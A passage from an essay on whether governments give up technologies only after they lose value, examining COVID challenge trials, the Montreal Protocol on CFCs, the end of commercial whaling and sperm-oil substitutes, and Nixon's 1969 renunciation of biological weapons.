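2. He takes an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and 1.1–1.4 million lives, and spreads it evenly over 25 months. That gives about $0.4–0.9 trillion and 44,000–56,000 deaths a month.
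3. Two months therefore come to $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 90,000–110,000 American deaths.
4. For the whole world he multiplies the money by four and the deaths by six, which gives some $3–7 trillion and 540,000–660,000 deaths.

Heninger also considers a much bolder plan, in which volunteers would have met infected patients in March 2020 with no preparation. That might have saved six months, but he calls it very speculative. Factories might not have been ready to make the vaccine, and the public might not have trusted it.

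The estimates depend heavily on the method. When Heninger instead compares American deaths in the first and second years of the pandemic, he finds only about 10,000 fewer deaths a month once people had vaccines. Having vaccines two months earlier would then have saved 20,000 American lives, around a fifth of the first figure. He regards both figures as underestimates.

The first step is the most doubtful. Heninger reports that researchers first have to grow the virus to a medical standard and find a dose that makes people only mildly ill, which usually takes 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation would have lasted until September and the trial until November, when the ordinary trials produced their results. To save two months, researchers would have had to finish preparing in less than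 eight months.

Więcek raises another problem in *Clinical trials for accelerating pandemic vaccines*. In October 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration told vaccine makers to collect two months of safety data on half of their participants. The date of approval depended on that rule, not on the wait for proof that the vaccines worked. A challenge trial with a hundred or so volunteers could not have supplied the safety data. Heninger accounts for this by assuming a larger safety trial alongside, as Eyal and his colleagues had proposed, but then the time saved depends on how quickly that trial could have enrolled people.

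American research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that judges whether it is ethical. The scientists and their institution get the prestige if a study leads to a discovery, but people blame the board if it goes badly. The board does not have to justify its decisions, and nobody can appeal them. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions of dollars more by finishing their vaccines two months sooner. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly, but on either view the companies had more to gain than the people who could stop them.

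The case of challenge trials supports the view that a useful technology can be restricted, at least when the law gives the decision to people who do not share in the benefit. Someone who thinks restraint comes only after a technology loses its value could answer that the ethics boards lost nothing by refusing, and that a government that badly wanted challenge trials could have changed the rules. Governments put great pressure on vaccine makers and regulators to go faster, but put little on the ethics boards.

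### How abandoned technologies come to look worthless

Challenge trials looked more valuable in the spring of 2020 than they do now. Więcek recalls that experts then thought a vaccine within 12 to 18 months was optimistic. A quicker trial might have saved a great deal of time if the wait had been that long, and people learned only later how fast the ordinary trials would be. Anyone who judges the decision to forgo challenge trials by what happened later will therefore underestimate what people thought they were giving up.

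Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that people undercount restraint in general, because they remember frightening new weapons and failed treaties but rarely hear about weapons that nobody built. Few people know, for example, that Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Historians also misread some of the cases they remember, concluding that a technology a state declined could never have worked. Each mistake removes a case from the useful technologies and adds it to the useless ones, which exaggerates how often states gave up only technologies that had no value. Suppose that states abandoned 20 technologies, ten useless and ten useful. If historians wrongly decide that four of the useful ones could never have worked, they will count 14 useless technologies and six useful ones.

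Abandoning a technology can reduce its value, so that a mistaken judgement that it was worth little becomes true. AI Impacts reports that the cost of nuclear power at first fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, as is usual for a new technology. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition slowed construction, and engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. Nuclear power is now too expensive to compete in many places. Because restraint is part of the reason for today's prices, someone who looks only at those prices might underestimate what countries gave up.

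Hindsight can also make a technology that was never built seem more useful than it would have been, because its failings never came to light. In early 1915 poison gas looked as though it might break the deadlock on the Western Front. If the powers had all renounced it a year earlier, a modern catalogue might well list it as a decisive weapon that they chose to give up. Maas's list includes a 250-year firearms ban in Tokugawa Japan, where guns had fallen out of use without a ban.

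The best protection against both errors is evidence from the time of the decision, because the real motive can be far from anything an economist would guess. In one of Maas's examples, England went centuries without mechanized sawmills since people widely but wrongly believed that Parliament had forbidden them.

### The Montreal Protocol

AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as a plausible case of resisted temptation but has not investigated the case. CFCs were cheap, nonflammable and not very poisonous, and by the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the theory but promised to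 stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because other propellants were available and cheap. Replacing CFCs in cooling was harder. DuPont spent some years looking for substitutes and identified several candidates, but they would have cost several times as much to make. The company largely gave up the search around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely.

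In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The following year DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFCs, though not for a phase-out. It said substitutes could be on the market in about five years if regulation made them worth producing.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989 and required industrial countries to cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. At the time, no company was selling a replacement for the CFC used in car air conditioners and household refrigerators. Chemists knew of HFC-134a, which later took over much of that market, but nobody had built a commercial plant for it or completed the long toxicity tests.

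DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. In early March 1988 three American senators reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the company's old promise, and he replied that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern latitudes. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The parties to the protocol agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

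The Montreal Protocol created a market for replacements by making CFCs scarce. Suppose, with invented prices, that a kilogram of CFC costs $1 and a kilogram of the substitute costs $4. No refrigerator maker will buy the substitute, so no chemical company will build a plant to make it. If governments then halve the supply of CFCs, buyers will bid up the price of what is left. Once it passes $4, the substitute will sell. Because the protocol scheduled its cuts years ahead, a company could build a plant knowing that it would have customers and that no rival could undercut it for long with CFCs. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made it harder to escape the rules by moving production abroad.

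Some users found that they did not need a replacement chemical. Electronics firms had been cleaning circuit boards with CFCs, and several switched to water-based cleaning or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. They had little reason to try this before the treaty. Most of the fall in the value of CFCs therefore came after governments restricted them, and largely because of those restrictions.

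Weapons bans may occasionally have a similar effect. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* notes that Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, and that Argentina also ended production, although neither country had joined the treaty against them. CSIS concedes that it is hard to prove the bans caused such changes, and a company can leave a market for many reasons.

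Those who think restraint comes only after a technology loses its value can reply that substitutes for CFCs were already in sight in 1987. DuPont had known of candidates for years and thought it could sell them within five years. Americans had lived without CFC spray cans for almost a decade. The treaty at first required only a 50 percent cut, spread over more than ten years, which left the most difficult uses for last. DuPont could also hope to earn more from a new market for expensive substitutes than it did from CFCs, which were a cheap commodity. And CFCs threatened every country that used them with more skin cancer, so their net value was lower than their usefulness suggests.

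All of this is true, and it explains why agreement came so quickly. But possible substitutes had been known since the 1970s, and DuPont had shelved them when it stopped expecting regulation. They became worth producing once the company believed that limits on CFCs were coming. The value-first view can explain the case only by counting substitutes that were not yet on the market and might have stayed in the laboratory for many more years without the restriction. However, the protocol is weak evidence that governments can restrict a valuable technology when nobody has any idea what would replace it, because DuPont's chemists at least had a list of compounds to try.

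## Commercial whaling and the order of substitutes and bans

Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, but whalers killed far more whales after the discovery of petroleum than before it. Manufacturers put whale products into margarine, soap, explosives and gear oil, and the substitutes for each use arrived at different times. In the familiar account, kerosene saved the whales by ending the need for whale oil. The historian Louis Stotz gave this account in 1938, and the economist William Nordhaus quoted him in a famous paper on the history of lighting. The order in that account is the reverse of what happened with CFCs, where governments set limits first and companies developed most of the replacements afterwards.

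Whalers sold two kinds of oil. Whale oil came from right whales, humpbacks and later blue and fin whales, and is a fat, like lard or palm oil. Sperm oil came from sperm whales and is chemically a liquid wax. Merchants priced the two separately from the eighteenth century, and Kugler writes that the contents of a sperm whale's head usually fetched three times as much as right whale oil. A good substitute for one oil was often a poor substitute for the other.

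### Lamp oil in the nineteenth century

Whale oil already had competitors when Edwin Drake struck petroleum in Pennsylvania in 1859. Messinger and Trembath report that in the 1850s the American coal gas market was about a quarter the size of the whale and fish oil market. By 1860 sales of lard oil were worth nearly as much as sales of sperm oil. Fressoz, in *More and More and More*, considers the stearic candle a more important competitor. Factories made these candles from the 1830s out of almost any animal or vegetable fat. He argues that if governments had banned whaling in 1850, farmers could have replaced the lost oil by growing a few percent more rapeseed, or merchants could have done so by importing slightly more palm oil.

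Whale oil was also expensive. A price list on a PBS page puts it at $1.30 to $2.50 a gallon around 1850, against 90 cents for lard oil and 50 cents for camphene, a bright but explosive mixture of alcohol and turpentine. Kerosene from petroleum cost about 60 cents when it arrived in the early 1860s. (Lewis (2026), in *Whale Oil*, gives the whale oil figures as a federal tax, apparently by mistake.)

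Cheaper fuels are one explanation for the decline of American whaling, and a shortage of whales is the other. Wagner (2011), in *Whale blubber and horse manure*, describes how the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi used production records to show that whale oil output peaked before 1850 and had fallen by more than half before kerosene became common. The whaling fleet kept growing for about a decade after the peak, so whalers were putting in more effort for less oil.

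Prices help to separate the two explanations, because a move to cheaper fuels would have forced whalers to cut their prices, while a growing scarcity of whales would have raised prices as output fell. Penn State's *Running Out of Whales* reports that the price rose from about $7 a gallon to almost $25 in today's money. Messinger and Trembath object that the number of sperm whales had fallen only modestly, and point out that the catch began to drop when the United States cut its tariff on British coal by 75 percent in 1846. Cheap coal gas may well have taken customers from the whalers, but it does not explain why the price rose.

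The Civil War reduced supply further, because Union whalers stayed in port for fear of Confederate raiders. When they sailed again, kerosene had taken much of their market. Chemistry World's *A reminder that technological developments aren't sufficient to solve environmental problems* reports that whale oil production had fallen 80 percent by 1870. Whale oil lost the lamp market without a government ban. Scarcity probably began the decline, and kerosene then prevented a recovery.

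### More whales after petroleum than before

Fressoz estimates that whalers killed around 250,000 sperm whales in the nineteenth century and 760,000 in the twentieth. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales of all large species between 1900 and 1999. Whaling peaked around 1960, a century after Drake's oil well, and whalers killed more than 80,000 whales in one year of the 1960s.

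Petroleum helped cause this slaughter, according to Richard York's 2017 paper, as summarized by Resilience. Whalers in sailing ships could catch right and sperm whales, which are slow, but rarely the faster blue and fin whales. Ships powered by coal and then diesel could keep up with them, and the Norwegian Svend Foyn's exploding harpoon made them easier to kill. Crews on factory ships could process a whale at sea instead of hauling it to a shore station. According to an observer in 1938, one factory ship could take more whales in a season than the American fleet of 1846, which had more than 700 vessels.

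Chris Smaje, a farmer and former social scientist, writes in Resilience's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020) that whalers killed about 6,000 blue whales a year around the First World War and nearly 30,000 in the 1930–31 season. By the 1950s they could find few blue whales and turned back to sperm whales, killing more of them in that decade than in the first half of the nineteenth century.

York generalizes from this that companies use new technology to increase profits, and that a substitute in one market does not stop them from looking for other markets. Messinger and Trembath agree with York that petroleum made industrial whaling possible, but disagree about why it ended.

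### Margarine and vegetable oil

Around 1900 chemists learned to turn liquid oils into solid fats by adding hydrogen (hydrogenation). Whale oil had smelled and tasted too strong to eat, but manufacturers could now make it into margarine. Between 1932 and 1936 whale oil made up 37 percent of British margarine and 13 percent of British soap. In 1938 the British government listed it with meat and sugar as essential to national defence.

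Hydrogenation also made whale oil easier to replace, since a factory could treat palm, coconut or groundnut oil in much the same way and buy whichever was cheapest. Fressoz reports that world exports of palm oil rose from 100,000 to 500,000 tonnes between the wars. A shortage of edible fats pushed up the price of whale oil again after 1945. But supplies of vegetable oil kept growing, and margarine makers gradually used more of it, though no whaling ban forced them to.

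Whaling continued for decades even though its customers had a good alternative. A substitute limits what buyers lose if the old product disappears, but it does not by itself put the seller out of business. Suppose, with invented prices, that vegetable oil costs $200 a tonne and a margarine maker thinks whale oil is just as good. Whalers then cannot charge more than $200. If a tonne costs them $150 to produce, they will keep hunting and make $50 on each one. If whales become so scarce that a tonne costs $210 to produce, they will stop, with or without a treaty.

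By the middle of the century, whale oil therefore had very little net value to countries that only bought it, while countries with whaling fleets still gained whatever profit the fleets made, plus the crews' jobs. The value-first view predicts that buyers would accept a ban easily and that whaling countries would resist it until their fleets had little left to earn.

### Sperm oil in gearboxes

Sperm oil was harder to replace. Gear teeth under heavy load squeeze out ordinary lubricating oil and grind against each other. Chemists found that sperm oil treated with about a tenth of its weight in sulphur prevented this without corroding the metal. According to Lubes'n'Greases' *Whale Oil*, manufacturers used the treated oil in gear oils, greases, automatic transmissions and metalworking fluids. The best lubricants for gearboxes and machine tools contained 5 to 20 percent whale oil, Fressoz reports,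 and aircraft engines needed it until the mid-1970s. General Motors used sperm oil in its transmissions until the 1972 model year, according to Jalopnik's *How Whale Oil Helped Cars Survive Before Modern Lubricants*.

The disagreement over whether bans or substitutes came first is mostly about the sperm oil market. Ed Conway credits "first, the whaling bans" with saving the whales. In his account, the bans created a shortage that forced lubricant makers to find something else, and spending on research into esters, the chemical family that includes sperm oil, rose sharply in the 1970s. Fressoz similarly holds that industry gave up sperm oil only because campaigners won a ban. He notes that companies began to stockpile it in 1970, expecting whaling to end, and that its price then reached a record high.

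Messinger and Trembath argue instead that the oil industry developed good replacements before the United States passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 and the Endangered Species Act of 1973. They write for the Breakthrough Institute, a research organization that favours technological solutions to environmental problems. Their evidence is a series of patents and industry papers, which fit into the following sequence.

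| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1939 | Herschel Smith of Gulf Oil obtains three patents on treating sperm oil with sulphur, which also mention synthetic sperm oils |
| December 1969 | Congress lets the Interior Department list species threatened anywhere in the world and stop imports of them |
| 1970 | The department lists the sperm whale and seven other whales, and importing sperm oil becomes illegal |
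| 1971 | Speakers at the grease industry's annual meeting discuss replacements |
| September 1972 | B. W. Hotten of Chevron Research reviews Smith's patents |
| October 1972 | Congress passes the Marine Mammal Protection Act |
| 1979 | Chemists publish tests of jojoba oil as a replacement |
| Late 1980s | Jojoba oil begins to sell widely |
| Early 1990s | A synthetic liquid wax replaces jojoba oil |

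Messinger and Trembath leave out the 1970 listing, which places the first American ban before the industry papers. In early 1971 the Animal Welfare Institute (1971) reported that the Interior Secretary, Walter Hickel, had already listed the sperm whale and the baleen whales, and that the Commerce Secretary, Maurice Stans, had issued an order that effectively ended American whaling. The speakers who discussed replacements at the 1971 meeting were therefore addressing customers who could no longer import the whale products being replaced.

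P. F. Thompson, who had worked on such additives for 20 years, reported that replacements containing sulphur, chlorine or both matched sperm oil in performance for the price, and that factories were already using most of them. J. M. Calkins of Calber Chemical went further, claiming they were as good as sperm oil products or better. Both worked in the trade that stood to sell the new additives. Another contributor was more cautious and said that some replacements would match sperm oil's general properties and value for money, but relatively few would have all of its qualities.

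Hotten's paper supports both sides. He wrote that most components of sperm oil were available from other sources, so replacing it depended more on economics than on chemistry. Messinger and Trembath take this to mean that industry was ready to switch to substitutes. But if cost was the obstacle, an import ban would remove it, as the limits on CFCs later did for refrigerants.

Other accounts from the time and since support the cautious contributor. Lubes'n'Greases reports that manufacturers tried lard oil, tallow and simpler esters, which found uses but did not perform as well as sperm oil. Science News' *50 years ago, scientists thought a desert shrub might help save endangered* (2022) reports that a short item in the magazine in March 1972 called carnauba wax, from Brazilian palms, the only substitute and an expensive one. That is hard to reconcile with Calkins's claim of the year before,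 unless the item referred only to the most demanding uses or was written without knowledge of the new additives.

Messinger and Trembath nevertheless have a point about timing. A replacement that factories were using in 1971 was probably under development before the import ban, though perhaps not before people expected the ban. Smith had mentioned synthetic versions in 1939. Yet the industry kept buying natural oil for the next 30 years, which suggests that the synthetic versions were not worth their cost while whalers could supply it. Sales of replacements before 1970 would show how far the industry had switched without the ban, but Messinger and Trembath cite none.

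Fressoz is less convincing when he says that if any substance saved the whales, it was jojoba, a desert shrub whose seeds contain an oil very similar to sperm oil. Nobody was growing jojoba as a crop in the early 1970s. *Extreme—Pressure lubricant tests on jojoba and sperm whale oils* (1979) found treated jojoba oil comparable or superior to treated sperm oil, but it appeared nine years after the import ban, and farmers took most of another decade to produce jojoba oil in quantity. In the meantime, manufacturers must have relied largely on additives like those Thompson described.

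The most likely account is that by 1970 chemists had replacements for sperm oil that were adequate for many purposes, though somewhat worse or more expensive. The ban made manufacturers accept these drawbacks, and later research reduced them. Sperm oil was losing net value before the ban but had not lost all of it. On this account, neither the view that substitutes came first nor the view that the ban forced their development is fully right. The account applies only to the United States, because whalers could still sell sperm oil elsewhere.

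York reports that whalers killed around 300,000 sperm whales in the twentieth century up to the middle of 1962, as many as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries together, and the same number again by 1972. Subtracting both figures from Fressoz's total of 760,000 leaves roughly 160,000 killed after 1972, when American manufacturers had already given up sperm oil.

### Running out of whales

Scarcity is a third explanation for the end of whaling, and it does not depend on whether substitutes came before bans. An Antarctic expedition needed a factory ship, a fleet of catcher boats and several hundred men, and these cost much the same whether or not they found whales. As the large species disappeared, crews had to kill more small whales to produce the same amount of oil. Britain and the Netherlands gave up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s because it no longer paid, and Norway followed before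 the end of the decade.

The International Whaling Commission, which governments created in 1946 to keep catches at a level the stocks could support, could have prevented overhunting. But the Animal Welfare Institute complained that members regularly voted behind closed doors for higher quotas than their own scientists recommended. Messinger and Trembath cite the Commission's long failure as evidence that regulation could not work until better substitutes existed, but it is equally good evidence that regulation could not work until few whales were left. Substitutes improved and whales became scarcer over the same decades, so the Commission's record alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

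Scarcity also changed the politics of whaling. A falling stock makes hunting less profitable, which lowers *g* in the earlier inequality, and gives campaigners their best argument, which raises *r*. Expected regulation may even speed up the decline. York argues that whalers tried to catch as many whales as they could before new limits took effect, which helped destroy the industry's value.

Not every fleet hunted for profit. In the 1960s the Soviet Union killed most of the humpbacks around Australia and New Zealand, though it had little use for their meat or oil, because its crews had to meet targets under the five-year plan. A private company earned less when its catches shrank, but a Soviet captain could still report success if he found enough whales to fill his quota.

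### The vote of 1982

Public opinion turned against whaling while whalers were still killing tens of thousands of animals a year. *Songs of the Humpback Whale*, an album of recordings released in 1970, sold more copies than any other environmental record. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for commercial whaling to stop for at least ten years, but the Commission rejected the idea the same year. In 1975 members of Greenpeace, a campaigning group founded in Canada, used small boats to confront a Soviet whaling fleet off California. According to Lewis, the whalers fired harpoons that narrowly missed some of the activists, and news organizations around the world covered the incident.

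Campaigners and sympathetic governments also encouraged countries that did not hunt whales to join the Commission, and its membership more than doubled in the decade before 1982. In July 1982 the Commission adopted the moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against.

Under the whaling convention, a member that formally objects to a decision within a set period does not have to obey it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban. The Japanese and Norwegian governments argued that some stocks, especially of the small minke whale, could support a limited hunt, and that the Commission's scientific committee had not advised a ban on all of them. Both countries also had coastal towns that depended partly on whaling. By then their whalers sold mostly meat, which palm oil and synthetic lubricants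 could not replace.

The United States put pressure on the countries that held out. Under laws of 1971 and 1979, it could block fish imports from a country that undermined whale conservation, and could cut that country's catch in American waters by at least half. Japan's catch off Alaska was worth much more than its whales. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and to end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to impose the cut. The threat added a political penalty for hunting whales without making them less useful to Japan. It worked only while Japan had something to lose, and by the end of the 1980s the United States had reserved those waters for its own boats.

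Peru also withdrew its objection. The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987 but never withdrew its objection, and Russia has kept the objection without using it.

The moratorium is still in place. Lewis describes Norway, Iceland and Japan as holding special permits for small-scale whaling, but their legal positions differ.

- **Norway** never accepted the moratorium. It resumed commercial hunting of minke whales in 1993 under its objection of 1982.
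- **Iceland** did not object in 1982. It left the Commission in 1992, came back in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.
- **Japan** hunted from 1987 under an exception for scientific research, and sold the meat. It left the Commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters.

### How the three tests come out

By 1982 whaling had lost most of its value to most countries. Lamp makers had dropped whale oil a century earlier, margarine makers had plenty of vegetable oil, and American lubricant makers had managed without sperm oil for about ten years. Whaling kept more of its value in Japan, Norway and Iceland, where people ate the meat.

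The American import ban of 1970 fits less well with the view that restraint comes only after a technology has lost its value. The price of sperm oil was at a record, and companies were hoarding it. The expected ban accounted for some of that price, so it overstates what the oil had been worth a year or two before. But companies would probably not have hoarded the oil if they could have replaced it at once with something just as good and no more expensive. The United States gave up a material that its car industry still wanted, although the country had very few whalers to object.

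The fall in value removed opponents of the moratorium, but it was not the motive, since nobody proposed a ban because whale oil had become cheap. Britain and the Netherlands, which had both sent fleets to the Antarctic after 1945, voted for the moratorium. The countries that resisted longest were mostly those that still had whalers and customers, as the value-first view predicts. Smaje lists several influences, including scarcity, substitutes, animal rights, direct action and global geopolitics, and thinks it impossible to say how much of the result was due to campaigners and changing public attitudes.

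Without the fall in whaling's value, the moratorium vote would probably have failed. It needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, and it got 25 of 32, or 78 percent. If Britain and the Netherlands had still had profitable fleets and had voted no, the count would have been 23 to 9, or 72 percent. Campaigners might have recruited more members to make up the difference, but more countries would then have joined Japan and the Soviet Union in objecting. The American ban might well have passed anyway, because the lubricant makers who opposed it had no power over the decision comparable to a whaling country's vote.

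### How much the whalers had already taken

Waiting for whaling to lose its value did great harm, because it lost value partly through the loss of the whales. Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, almost all of them before the zero limits took effect. About two-thirds were killed in or near the Antarctic, according to Clapham, a biologist who worked on the estimate. Smaje reports that hunting reduced blue whales to about 4 percent of their original number in less than a century.

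For much of that time, the Commission did not know how many whales its members were killing. Rocha and colleagues estimate that the Soviet Union caught 534,204 whales and failed to report 178,811 of them, about a third. The deception was worst for humpbacks. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* says Soviet fleets reported killing 2,710 in the Southern Hemisphere but actually killed about 48,000. Captains disguised their ships and falsified scientific data to hide the extra catch, so even quotas that followed the scientists' advice would have rested on false figures.

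Whales breed slowly and have recovered unevenly in the forty years since large-scale hunting ended. Minke whales, which the big fleets ignored until they had used up the larger species, are numerous again in many places. The Antarctic blue whale and the North Atlantic right whale are still close to extinction.

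## Biological weapons and the US decision of 1969

In November 1969 Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, which American scientists had only recently learned to make well. His decision is easier to study than the end of whaling because one government made it in about six months and its secret papers are now public. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the minutes of the meeting at which Nixon's advisers discussed the weapons, along with the papers they had read beforehand. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, points out that neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentions the decision in his memoirs. So the papers are the best evidence of what officials thought the weapons were worth before they knew how the decision would turn out.

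Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, lists the contents of the Army's small arsenal in his review for Issues in Science and Technology. The Army had two microbes that kill, those that cause anthrax and tularemia, and three that usually leave people too ill to fight. It also had two toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. It kept these agents in bomblets and spray tanks in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

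Secret trials had shown that biological weapons could work on a large scale. On 20 nights in 1964, an attack aircraft released bacteria over the Pacific, upwind of caged monkeys on a line of tugboats. In the largest test, the cloud was 32 miles long and drifted more than 60 miles before the bacteria stopped being infectious. Tucker concludes that an attacker could have infected a whole city's population.

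### The review of May to November

Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons on 30 April 1969, because he expected criticism of both programmes to grow. Kissinger ordered one on 28 May.

Criticism of American chemical and biological weapons was already considerable. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 a test of nerve gas in Utah had gone wrong and killed 3,000 sheep. *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright, 1990) describes congressional hearings on the dangers of storing and moving chemical weapons. In mid-1969 a Senate committee voted to cut the entire $16 million for offensive chemical and biological research. In Geneva, Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted one that covered chemical weapons too.

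The Defense Department was late with its part of the review, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Meanwhile, Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that the American delegation would be in difficulty if the government still had no position.

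The Pentagon was divided. Laird's office recommended giving up the weapons and doing research only for defence, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep the weapons. The staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence and foreign policy, wrote in a summary for a meeting on 30 October that every agency "except possibly" the Joint Chiefs opposed keeping a full arsenal. Somebody later added by hand, beside the recommendation for defensive research, that all the other agencies agreed "except JCS".

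### The case against the weapons

A panel of the president's science advisers had already recommended during the summer that the United States renounce biological weapons, stop buying materials for them and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, passed the recommendation on to Kissinger on 22 October and said he agreed. Kissinger had also received studies from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of his, who argued that the weapons were very risky and of little use.

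Delay was one of the main problems with using biological weapons to retaliate. DuBridge told the Council that an infection might take two weeks to appear and that retaliation might take two weeks more. The Council's staff also expected delays in detecting an attack, delivering a counterattack and waiting for the enemy to fall ill. The threat of illness a month later would do little to deter a government that also had to fear nuclear missiles.

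The advisers also doubted that an army could control the effects. A small amount of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles, and DuBridge said that nobody knew how the disease would spread or whether it would cause an epidemic. But according to a footnote in the longer paper that Council members received before their meeting, tests so far suggested that an army could control the agents in attacks smaller than a strategic one, though it would need large safety zones.

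The argument that lethal biological weapons were redundant applied even if they worked. The Council's staff described them as useful mainly against whole populations, which nuclear weapons could already destroy. In an all-out nuclear exchange, the biological weapons would probably add nothing. The staff concluded that they had "no clearly defined military utility".

The case for weapons that only made people ill was somewhat stronger. Supporters thought they might help before an amphibious landing, or allow troops to capture a place with fewer deaths. But the staff saw an advantage only if the United States used them first, against an unprepared enemy that could not retaliate. Most countries, including most American allies, would have regarded such an attack as illegal.

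### What the Joint Chiefs wanted

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the arsenal when the Council met on 18 November. He said its main value was deterrence, and did not claim that it could win a war. He admitted that the country had pounds of the agents rather than tons. If an enemy used disease as a weapon, he said, the United States would have to respond with massive conventional or nuclear force, and a nuclear response risked escalation.

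He then argued that the weapons were cheap to keep. Agents and delivery systems cost about $7 million a year. The factory at Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but would need two to three years to reopen if the government closed it. Since nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the stockpile and the option of making more.

Wheeler was treating the arsenal as insurance. An army may reasonably keep a weapon it expects never to use if the weapon is cheap and would take years to replace. But a few pounds of agent offered little protection. The Council's staff had noted that a full capability would require a larger programme, so a serious deterrent would have cost more.

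DuBridge questioned the value of biological weapons for retaliation. Wheeler soon gave way, saying "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]", and asked for a minimal defensive research programme. Laird spoke only after this concession. He said that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the country should renounce them. Wheeler and Laird both wanted above all to keep chemical weapons, and Wheeler may have thought biological weapons were not worth a fight.

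Kissinger told Nixon in a memorandum the day before the meeting that all agencies except the Joint Chiefs supported research for defence only. Later accounts can give the impression that the military never objected. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) relates that the Council "overwhelmingly agreed" that biological weapons were unnecessary, and leaves out the Joint Chiefs' dissent. It describes the end of the meeting fairly well, and William Rogers, the Secretary of State, remarked at the time that there was not much disagreement. The minutes are a summary by an unknown note-taker, so one shouldn't rely too heavily on any single sentence. Together with Kissinger's memorandum, though, they leave little doubt that the Joint Chiefs objected and that their objection was weak.

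The military's weak resistance fits the view that governments give up what they do not need. If the officers responsible for fighting a war with the Soviet Union had thought biological weapons important, Wheeler probably would not have conceded them in the same meeting.

### Why Nixon gave them up in 1969

The redundancy of biological weapons explains why the United States lost little by giving them up, but not why it did so in 1969. It had possessed nuclear weapons since 1945 and still built its factory for brucellosis bacteria at Pine Bluff in 1953. It then spent 16 years improving weapons that its nuclear arsenal had arguably made superfluous from the start. Their net value was low in 1969 but had not recently fallen, and the trials of the 1960s had made them more credible.

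The change was political. Laird had asked for the review because he expected criticism, and on the eve of the Council meeting he told Kissinger by telephone that nobody could support biological warfare, though people could support biological research. The Council's staff judged that keeping a full arsenal would cause "unacceptable" political harm with no military advantage to offset it. In terms of the earlier inequality, the weapons had a small net value, and the political gain from giving them up (*r*) had grown to exceed it.

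Nixon wanted the credit. He asked for a positive public statement that would present the decision as an example of the right leadership. According to his chief of staff's diary, which Wampler cites, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff the day after the announcement that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it. DuBridge also urged wide publicity, to overcome the cynicism he thought years of unclear policy had caused.

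Sincere revulsion may also have mattered. Tucker believes that an old aversion to poison and disease has helped keep governments from using them as weapons. Nixon opened the meeting by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant. Such remarks are hard to weigh because politicians tend to make the same decision whether they feel disgust themselves or expect voters to feel it.

#### Protecting chemical weapons and the war in Vietnam

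Laird also wanted to save the chemical arsenal. He warned the Council that it was "falling into a bad trap" by discussing chemical and biological weapons together, because people who opposed biological warfare then opposed chemical warfare as well. Nixon agreed to separate them. In the order that followed, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger told officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer instead to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme.

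The plan had limited success. Mauroni observes that Congress and others kept treating chemical and biological weapons together, which made it very hard to modernize the chemical arsenal. Wright notes that the United States produced no chemical weapons between 1969 and December 1987. Giving up one weapon to protect another can therefore encourage critics to ask that the second be given up too.

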